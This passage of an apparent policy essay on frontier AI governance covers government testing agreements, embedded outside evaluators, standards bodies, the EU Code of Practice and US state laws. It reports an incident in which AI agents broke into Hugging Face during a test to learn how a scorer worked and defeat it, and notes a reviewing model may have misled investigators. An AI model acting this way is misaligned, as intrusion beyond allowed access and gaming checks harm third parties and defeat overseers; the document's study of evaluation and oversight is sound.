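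Evaluators from across government may take part in the testing, and they give feedback through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", so the developer presumably hears what the testers found.

NIST's announcement contains no rule on who may publish results and does not identify any of the 40 evaluations. The public therefore knows that officials are testing models but knows little about what they have learned. Private evaluators may also need permission to publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

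Nothing in the announcement lets CAISI stop a release after a bad test result. The developer can retrain the model, strengthen its safeguards, delay the launch or go ahead. To require a change or a delay, officials need some other legal power. The Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs, used such a power in June 2026 to restrict Anthropic's models. A developer might reasonably wonder whether evidence it shares with CAISI's scientists could later support an order against it.

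MeriTalk reports that CAISI renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements therefore outlasted the Biden administration, unlike the binding reporting duties it imposed. A loose arrangement may survive a change of government more easily because new officials can revise it without seeming to endorse the old policy. But the public may then struggle to tell which promises are still in force.

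UK AISI also has no legal right to access models and depends on developers' consent. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release, and published reports on both. UK AISI has said that it is not a regulator, that it doesn't declare models safe, and that developers decide whether to release their models. It has kept some of its methods confidential because a company that knew every test question could train its model to pass.

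### METR's investigation at OpenAI

Testing before release would probably have missed OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the incident to argue that outsiders must be able to examine models during development and internal use, since much can go wrong before a product is finished.

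After the attack, OpenAI agreed on 29 July that METR, an outside AI safety nonprofit, would answer seven questions about the agents' actions and reasoning. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI also chose the period to be studied, 26 June to 13 July. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, began by spending two days on OpenAI's premises.

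At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited the team back twice, for a total of six days. The investigators ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

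The results included findings that nobody could have made from outside. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the secret answers to their tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would disqualify them for finding the answers the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

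The investigation also had considerable limits. The investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and locked away. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether it belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed the published report to quote 30 snippets of the agents' raw reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

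The team also had far too much material to read, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although copies of that model made up about 5% of the attackers. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators. OpenAI supplied roughly $400,000 worth of computing for this analysis free of charge.

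Rhodes's theory fits the case well. OpenAI needed a credible outsider, METR needed the evidence OpenAI held, and the two negotiated the rules between them. Trust can also affect such work. METR depends on good relations with companies, and it acknowledged that a fear of discouraging future invitations influenced some of its judgements while it was drafting and negotiating redactions, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

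The model of rule-maker, intermediary and target fits less well, because no public authority set the questions or received the report on the public's behalf. OpenAI was the target of the investigation and also wrote many of its rules, so it largely decided which embarrassing questions the investigators could ask. This does not make the findings false, and several embarrassed the company.

### Evaluators inside the companies

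In September, Amodei of Anthropic and Altman of OpenAI promised to embed evaluators with access like that of an employee. Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work on this basis. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* adds that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

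UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, drawing on TechCrunch, describes a three-tier system of evaluators with METR at the top. Evaluators on the lowest tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those on the middle tier see more and may publish without approval. For METR, Anthropic gave up the right to block publication and kept only the right to request redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of a model's architecture.

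The first test of the company's openness had mixed results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, which is much broader than the categories described in October. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, because a good account of how to automate AI research could also help others do it. However, the redactions leave readers unable to check the most important steps of the argument.

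A month later, OpenAI announced its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which gives four organisations different tasks. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

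Critics said this was much less than employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that the assessors have narrow tasks and cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and if anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the access over time.

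The rules on conversation also limit what the assessors can publish. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that her team skipped a safety check before a training run. If the logs are too incomplete to verify this and OpenAI will not confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot report what the engineer said.

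Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its policies on sensitive information. According to the CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva, two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Whoever is right, evaluators who depend on candid conversations have a problem if staff think they could lose their jobs for speaking openly.

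| Arrangement in 2026 | Outside team | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR tests GPT-5.6 Sol | Access to models and written answers | OpenAI must approve the whole account |
| METR investigates the July attack | Three people, six days on site | OpenAI may redact nearly anything non-public |
| METR works inside Anthropic | Six people with employee-level access | Narrow redactions as announced, much broader ones in the November report |
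| Apollo works inside OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

### Does the state orchestrate any of this?

Showing orchestration would require finding a government that gave evaluators real support in order to influence developers. The work should also differ from what the evaluators and developers would have done on their own.

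By that standard, the government did not orchestrate the July investigation. METR devised most of the questions, and OpenAI supplied the data and computing power. The Decoder reports that METR had been calling on companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst. The US government benefited because officials could read the findings without paying for them or collecting them.

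It is less clear whether the embedded evaluators are an example of orchestration. Trump endorsed outside auditing by signing the Accord, which both Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned when they announced their arrangements. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concludes from OpenAI's announcement that political pressure had forced the company to act. California sued OpenAI the same week over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. But Amodei and Altman had made their pledges more than two weeks before the Accord. The Accord also gives evaluators no money, no official questions and no agency to report to. At most this was weak orchestration, because the president endorsed something that companies had already offered to do.

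The endorsement may even have lowered expectations. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its November scheme as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, much stronger promise. A company that has made two promises will prefer to be judged by the easier one, especially when the president has endorsed it.

Britain has done more that counts as orchestration. In 2023 the taskforce that became UK AISI announced partnerships with outside groups, including the team that is now METR. The institute later released its testing software, Inspect, for free, which helps evaluators it cannot command and makes it easier for them to produce comparable results. When the institute hires a group for a particular test, the relationship is closer to delegation. CAISI's agreements with developers are collaboration, because the agency's own scientists deal directly with companies that may refuse.

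One could also argue that the companies are the orchestrators. A developer picks a respected evaluator, gives it computing power and access, and gains credibility with the public and with lawmakers, whose behaviour it would like to influence. This reading explains why companies choose the evaluators and the topics, but it is too cynical as a full account, since METR and Apollo have aims of their own and insisted on the right to describe the limits of their work. Still, the orchestrator in this theory need not be a government, and researchers should not assume that it is.

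### Weak points

A developer can withdraw an evaluator's access, decline to renew an agreement, narrow the next set of questions or choose a more lenient evaluator, all without giving a reason. Evaluators who know this may soften their reports without being asked. Anthropic compared its arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but those inspectors have a legal right to be there, so a bank cannot remove them.

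The teams are also small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people could not audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The six-day investigation at OpenAI supports his view, since three experienced investigators with almost unlimited computing still had to leave most of the reading to a model they did not trust.

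Evaluators' financial ties to developers create conflicts of interest. METR took no fee from OpenAI for the July investigation but accepted the free computing. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work as an evaluator, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's October statement says that evaluators should not depend on the company financially. Accenture might be large enough to meet that standard, but a valuable partnership could still influence it. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before hiring it as an assessor.

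People also move between these organisations. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit from which METR grew, and became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a case for more rigorous outside assessment, is also a former OpenAI employee. Very few people understand frontier models well without having worked with the companies that build them, so a strict ban on such moves could keep evaluators independent but leave them without the knowledge they need. Disclosure and waiting periods are a reasonable compromise, and OpenAI's protocols for its assessors cover both. These measures do less to address friendships or the assumptions shared by people who trained in the same few places.

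Defenders of voluntary access can reply that it already produces knowledge that no law has yet delivered. No American statute would have given three outsiders access to the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack within weeks. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand access to general-purpose models for evaluation, but that power does not seem to have led to a comparably detailed public report. OpenAI's researchers might also have been less willing to explain their data to a regulator that arrived with lawyers.

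This is a good reason to keep the present arrangements while legislators work on something better, but a weaker reason to do without a legal right of access, because a government could have both. Bank examiners, for example, talk informally with staff who know that the examiners could insist on access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also points out that evaluators achieve little if their findings do not influence a company's decisions, a problem that access alone would not solve. None of the published arrangements obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to delay a training run or a release because an outside evaluator has found a problem.

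## Standards, codes of practice and their route into law

OpenAI defended the limits on its embedded assessors partly by saying that no standards yet exist for such work. A technical standard is a document describing an agreed way of doing something, such as testing a product or running a safety department. Companies can ignore most standards without breaking any law, but a standard can matter almost as much as a statute once customers, insurers, judges or legislators rely on it.

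### How a committee makes a standard

Suppose, after the break-ins of summer 2026, Britain's national standards body wants an international standard for isolating the computers on which companies test AI agents. It would probably propose it to SC 42, the joint AI subcommittee of two private organisations, ISO and IEC.

1. The countries on the subcommittee vote on whether to start. ISO and IEC do not set their own agenda, as *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) explains, so a danger that no member raises gets no standard.
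2. A working group of experts writes a draft and revises it as national bodies send comments.
3. The group looks for consensus, which in ISO's usage means that no important party still firmly opposes a substantial point. Unanimity is unnecessary.
4. Each participating country casts one vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of them approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative.
5. ISO and IEC publish the text and sell it, because royalties help to fund them. They usually revise a standard every five years, though the committee may start sooner.

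ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, according to Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, an Oxford study that draws on 50 interviews with experts on AI standards. If Britain proposed its standard in January 2027, companies could expect it between July 2028 and January 2030.

### What the existing standards cover

NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, published the best-known American text, the AI Risk Management Framework, in January 2023. It wrote the framework after consulting companies and researchers, without putting it to a ballot. The framework groups its advice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. A bank that uses AI to screen loan applications might map whom a wrong decision would hurt, measure how often the system errs for different groups, manage the worst errors first, and name the people responsible. Very little of this is specific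 to frontier models. A July 2024 supplement on generative AI is more relevant to them, since its list of risks includes help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but it sets no level of danger at which a company should withhold a model.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and how the organisation audits itself. Both a frontier developer and a shop that uses a chatbot can meet it. Anthropic is certified under the standard, which is evidence about the company's management but not about the safety of any particular model. Roberts and Ziosi found that companies were beginning to use 42001, although their interviewees described low adoption of international AI standards in general.

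The European Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for AI that the EU's AI Act classes as "high-risk", such as systems that screen job applicants. The two organisations have adopted some ISO/IEC texts, but others were inadequate for the Act. A company can satisfy a typical ISO risk standard by managing risks to its own objectives, whereas the Act protects other people's health, safety and rights. The request does not cover the Act's duties for frontier models; for those, the EU relies on a code of practice.

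### How a voluntary standard comes to govern

A large customer can make a standard compulsory for its suppliers. If a health ministry buys chatbots only from companies with a 42001 certificate, a supplier that wants the contract has to get one. In some industries a few dominant buyers have changed their suppliers' conduct this way. Roberts and Ziosi expect less of this in AI, because customers come from every part of the economy and few have much power over a leading developer.

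Insurers have a financial interest in safety. American fire insurers supported Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in the 1890s, because bad wiring burned down buildings they had insured. An insurer could charge an AI developer less for following a recognised standard. Insurance works poorly for the worst accidents, since nobody has the loss data to set a price and the damage could exceed what any insurer can pay.

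Judges may consider standards when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. In a 1932 American case, two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owners of these two tugs liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. A developer that follows a published standard therefore has a good argument in court but could still lose, and a developer that ignores the standard may struggle to justify its decision.

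Certification makes these routes easier to use, because a buyer, an insurer or a judge can check for a certificate instead of studying the company. But language models change so often that a certificate for a model might soon lose its value. Some experts in the Oxford study thought certifying organisations might be better.

Legislators can also refer to a standard in a statute. Texas protects a company that discovers its own violation of the state's AI law through an internal review, provided the company substantially complies with NIST's generative AI supplement or a similar framework. The EU goes further with harmonised standards. According to recital 117 of the AI Act, a company that complies with such a standard benefits from a "presumption of conformity" once the Commission's AI Office has assessed the standard as suitable. The regulator then assumes that the company has met the duties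 the standard covers unless it has evidence to the contrary.

A law that depends on standards can be delayed when the standards are late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027, depending on when the standards were ready, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The final amendments postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

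### Should standards bodies write the safety rules?

Someone who wants ISO or a similar body to set safety rules for frontier models has to believe that the body has the expertise, that consensus produces good rules, and that the process is fast enough.

SC 42's expertise in frontier AI is doubtful. It has 45 participating countries and 25 observers. Many of its delegates know management systems and the wording of standards well, but knowledge of frontier models is concentrated in a few companies, government institutes and nonprofits. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that OpenAI and several other advanced developers were largely absent from the committees because they had no tradition of such work and little reason to learn the procedures. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* rates a group with SC 42's membership high on legitimacy but low on expertise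 and responsiveness. These ratings are the paper's own judgements, but the interviews are consistent with them.

Government testing institutes could supply some of the missing knowledge. The 2024 paper suggests dividing the work among three groups. Like-minded governments that signed the Seoul Declaration could agree on safety thresholds, the United States and China could work on plans for responding to incidents, and a broad group of countries could develop shared methods for studying how models work internally.

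Consensus is most useful where everyone gains from doing the same thing. Railway companies want their tracks to connect, so they have good reason to agree on a gauge and keep to it. Safety standards, however, mostly protect outsiders, while the companies negotiating them bear the cost, so the text that nobody opposes may be a weak one.

Participation is also unequal. One interviewee contrasted large technology companies' well-paid experts, who spend 80 hours a week on standards, with civil society representatives, who struggle to find five hours. Some companies place experts on several national committees, which partly gets around the rule of one vote per country. Delegates from poorer countries often abstain. Organisers have tried to bring in more people, but newcomers sometimes reopen points on which the group had nearly agreed, which slows the process further.

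Technical committees have little practice in settling disagreements about values. Roberts and Ziosi use fairness as an example. Under an American rule of thumb, a hiring system may be discriminatory if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most favoured group. One interviewee said it would be illegal in Britain to deploy a system that followed a standard based on this rule. Deciding how much catastrophic risk the public should bear is at least as political.

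Speed is the weakest part of the argument for standards. Anthropic issued three new versions of its safety policy in less than two months in 2026, while an ISO committee needs at least 18 months to produce one text. ISO and IEC have faster procedures, including one by which an outside organisation submits a finished specification for approval. Roberts and Ziosi consider even these too slow for AI, and warn that lighter scrutiny would make it easier for companies to capture the process.

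They conclude that standards bodies should keep to settled, "trailing-edge" problems and leave the "leading edge" to others. For example, an ISO standard might require a developer to test for dangerous abilities, record the results and give someone authority to act on them, while a faster organisation would specify the tests and update them as models change. Two such organisations, MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, already have formal links to the ISO/IEC committees, but links with the government institutes appear weak.

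This is a sensible division of labour, though fairness may be an unusually hard case. Engineers from rival companies could probably agree much sooner on how to store model weights securely than on what makes a chatbot fair. Roberts and Ziosi say they did not design the case to represent all of AI. Their proposal also gives whoever writes the specifications a lot of influence. If the Frontier Model Forum wrote them, a standard backed by ISO's reputation could require tests that developers had chosen for themselves.

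### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act places broad duties on companies with the most advanced models, such as assessing and mitigating systemic risks and keeping the models secure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out steps for meeting these duties. Independent experts wrote it with contributions from nearly 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

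The Act set a deadline of 2 May for the code. *Article 56* allowed the Commission to impose its own common rules if no adequate code was ready by 2 August. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed the code on 1 August (Latham & Watkins, *EU AI Act*).

The code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, is only for the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought this chapter went far beyond what the industry was then doing.

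The chapter is detailed. Commitment 8, for example, requires a company to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, a board committee might oversee the work, a senior executive might own the risk, a risk officer might support and monitor the executive, and an internal auditor might check all three. The company must describe this arrangement in its safety framework and give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

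The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these sentences as a lawyer would a statute, by their ordinary meaning, the surrounding text and related law, and their purpose.

### What signing gives a company, and what Meta must do instead

A signatory can point to the code to show that it complies with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials then focus on whether the company follows the code, and they promised to treat early signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. With the code, a company's lawyers don't have to guess what "assess and mitigate" requires, but following it carries less legal weight than the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

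A company may withdraw its signature from the code at any time, but it remains bound by the Act. This is the main difference between the code and the White House Accord, whose signatories are not bound by a comparable statute if they leave.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta is not on the list. It announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

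If Meta offers a general-purpose model in Europe, it has to tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the Act. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares a company's own measures with those in the code. If the code calls for an outside evaluator and Meta relies on its own team, for example, Meta would need to argue that its team is just as likely to find a dangerous ability. Meta should also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because officials will know less about how the company works.

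Officials will still assess Meta against the code even though it refused to sign. Refusing does let Meta design different measures, and if Meta is right that the code demands more than the Act, it can comply with the law by doing less than its rivals. But it would have to persuade the Commission, or eventually a court, that its reading is correct.

The Commission could also leave developers much less choice about whether to follow a code, because Recital 117 allows it to approve one and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The code remains voluntary for now.

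### What changed on 2 August 2026

Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the duties for new models became binding in August 2025, but that for the first year the Commission could not investigate companies, order them to correct problems or fine them. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require changes. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

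The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The office sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

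Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. He interprets the requests to mean that the office now expects a company to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. The Act requires only adequate means of meeting its duties. If Mätzler is right, the voluntary code has become the normal measure of compliance even for companies that rejected it.

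The code is also acquiring a more definite meaning. Signatories meet in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the office told them in July 2026 that a company's analysis of how people use a model can form part of its post-release risk assessment. The office also said that companies may rely on "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. These clauses let a developer judge a model by the danger it adds to what already exists, which is attractive to a company whose rival has just released something dangerous. In the terms of Abbott and colleagues, delegation has increased, because a public body now interprets a text that companies signed voluntarily.

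By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the year's safety incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups and several researchers and politicians asked the Commission to follow its questions, where necessary, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

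Staffing will limit how far the AI Office can do this. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, estimated that the office would need at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The EU's arrangement fits that assumption only if the office has enough experts to judge those practices.

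### Which promises American states turned into duties

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul a legal requirement. A large frontier developer must publish a framework, follow it, and explain how it draws on national and international standards and industry best practices. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, contains a similar requirement.

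| Practice | Earlier voluntary form | What state legislators did |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a safety framework | Company policies from 2023; the Seoul promise of 2024 | California and New York require large developers to publish one and follow it |
| Describing a new model | White House promise of 2023 to report publicly on abilities and limits | California requires a report when a developer releases a frontier model |
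| Warning of incidents | White House promise to "work toward" sharing information | California requires a report within 15 days, New York within 72 hours |
| Submitting to outside checks | Private testing arrangements | California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would reward certification without requiring it |

The laws changed companies' practices least where these were already well established, as with safety frameworks. They changed incident reporting much more, because companies now have a deadline for it.

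A framework can still be weak under SB 53. The company chooses its own thresholds and can revise them, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore still have dropped its implied promise to pause. But ignoring a framework while it is in force is unlawful, whereas before 2026 a company mostly risked embarrassment. A company whose practice departs from its policy therefore takes a greater risk, at least if someone inside reports it.

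### Licensing private standard-setters

SB 813 resembles a proposal by Dean Ball, a policy researcher, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license several private organisations to write safety standards and certify developers. Developers could choose whether to join and which organisation to use. Their chosen organisation would audit them every year, and in return they would gain protection from certain lawsuits.

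The protection would cover harm from a customer's misuse. If a criminal used a certified company's model to defraud pensioners, the victims could sue the company only if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The company would remain liable for its own use of a model, so such protection would not have helped OpenAI when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

Ball's case depends partly on the faults of American injury law. Nearly all lawsuits end in dismissal or settlement, so courts produce few precedents, and juries have made very different awards for similar injuries. Roughly half the money goes to lawyers and other costs, while a federal scheme for vaccine injuries delivers about 85% to victims. He also compares AI with the telephone network, whose owners do not pay for frauds that callers commit. The comparison is imperfect because an AI developer, unlike a telephone company,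 trains its product to give advice, and can also train it to refuse fraudsters and test whether it does.

Competition among private regulators might produce better methods, or it might send developers to the most lenient regulator. Ball's safeguard is to let the commission revoke the licence of any regulator it finds negligent, which would also remove protection from every developer that regulator had certified. Careful companies would have a reason to avoid a lax regulator. But the commission might hesitate to punish several innocent companies for the failure of one, and a large regulator could become almost impossible to close.

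Credit-rating agencies are a worrying precedent. American regulators officially recognised the main agencies, and the companies that issued securities chose and paid them. The agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. Ball suggests limits on staff from the AI industry and rules against owning its shares. These would reduce personal conflicts of interest, but the certifiers would still compete for the developers' business.

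Other scholars want more liability for developers. Gabriel Weil, a law professor whose work Ball cites, sees tort law as a way to reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for dangers that no standard mentions, and a certificate that protects it from liability would weaken that reason. Ball partly answers this objection by suggesting that protection could end above a set amount of damage, such as $500 million, or that courts could presume a certified developer took reasonable care unless victims prove otherwise. The second version seems preferable because it rewards certification while still letting people with good evidence sue.

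### When soft rules have become hard ones

Legislators have found it easiest to adopt practices that companies had already put in writing. California could require a safety framework because several existed and officials could check whether a company had one. Nobody has turned the 2023 promise to help with society's greatest challenges into a legal duty, and it is hard to see what such a duty would require companies to do.

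Putting the voluntary rules into law was also easier because the leading developers could comply at modest cost. They had already hired the testers and written the policies, so a law mainly burdened rivals that had done less. The voluntary rules gave legislators something to copy in these cases, although critics suspect that companies also adopt such rules to prevent stricter laws.

Companies were willing to make the White House commitments of 2023, but that was not enough to get Congress to replace them with a law. European legislators had already created the duties and threatened to have the Commission write the details if the code failed. The form of the law also matters, since a new president could revoke Biden's reporting duties in a day, whereas repealing a statute takes another vote.

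A legal duty that no one can enforce is binding only on paper, as the first year of the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models showed. The AI Office now has enforcement powers, but how much it can check will depend on its staffing.

The promise to hold back a dangerous model remains the least binding of developers' commitments. Signatories to the EU's code commit to proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, but they write the criteria themselves. California requires a company to follow its own framework but does not limit how much risk the framework may allow. Both require, or nearly require, developers to have a procedure for deciding what is too dangerous, but the decision is still mostly the company's unless the EU's AI Office is prepared to overrule it.

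## Voluntary cooperation under threat of compulsion

Frontier developers mostly decide for themselves which models are too dangerous to release. In June 2026 the US government effectively forced one company to withdraw two released models. Two weeks later it asked another company to limit a launch, and that company agreed without a legal order. A common explanation is that companies cooperate voluntarily when they expect something worse if they refuse.

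### The shadow of hierarchy

In the 1990s the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf described negotiations that take place "in the shadow of hierarchy", where all parties know that the state could settle the matter alone. Suppose a minister asks supermarkets to charge for plastic bags. They will offer a real charge if she can probably get a bag tax through parliament next year, even if she never mentions the tax. If her government has just lost its majority, they may offer only to study the question.

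In *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, Héritier and Lehmkuhl (2008) ask whether newer forms of governance, such as self-regulation, can work without hierarchy, which they take to include both legislative and executive decisions. In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, a study of European environmental policy, Héritier and Eckert (2008) found that the threat of legislation made industries willing to regulate themselves. The drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI worked under a similar threat, since the European Commission could have imposed its own rules if they had failed.

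Tanja Börzel and Thomas Risse pointed out in 2010 that a government that lacks expertise or votes needs companies' help the most, but its threats are also the least believable. A government that could easily act alone can get cooperation but has less use for it. The theory therefore fits best where a government could impose rules, but only with difficulty.

### The enforcement pyramid

Scharpf's idea concerns who makes the rules. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite ask how an official should treat a company that may be breaking them. They draw the options as a pyramid, with the mildest and most common at the bottom:

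1. persuasion;
2. a warning letter;
3. a civil penalty;
4. criminal prosecution;
5. suspension of the company's licence;
6. permanent loss of the licence.

A food inspector who found a dirty kitchen would first explain what was wrong. She would move up the pyramid if the owner ignored her and come back down once he cleaned the kitchen. If she began with prosecution, she would antagonise owners who were willing to comply, but if she never went beyond persuasion, owners could easily exploit her. She can usually be polite because the owner knows that she could close the restaurant.

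Intermediate sanctions matter as much as the most severe one. If an agency's only sanction is to close the company that supplies a city's electricity, the company can reasonably doubt that the agency will ever use it. An official who can only talk to a developer or take its main product off the market has a similar problem.

### A simple bargaining model

Voluntary agreements can be cheaper than laws because companies choose their own methods and officials have less to administer, as Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, point out. The two economists' model of how a threat produces such agreements appeared in a journal the following year as *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In its simplest form, a company accepts a voluntary burden that costs it *v* if

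*v* ≤ *p* · *m*,

where *p* is the chance that a law will pass if there is no agreement and *m* is what the law would cost the company.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a law on testing AI models would cost a developer 100. If the law has a 20% chance of passing, the developer expects to lose 20 by refusing to cooperate, so it will volunteer for measures costing up to 20. If a serious accident raises the chance to 60%, the developer will accept measures costing up to 60, even though the proposed law has not changed.

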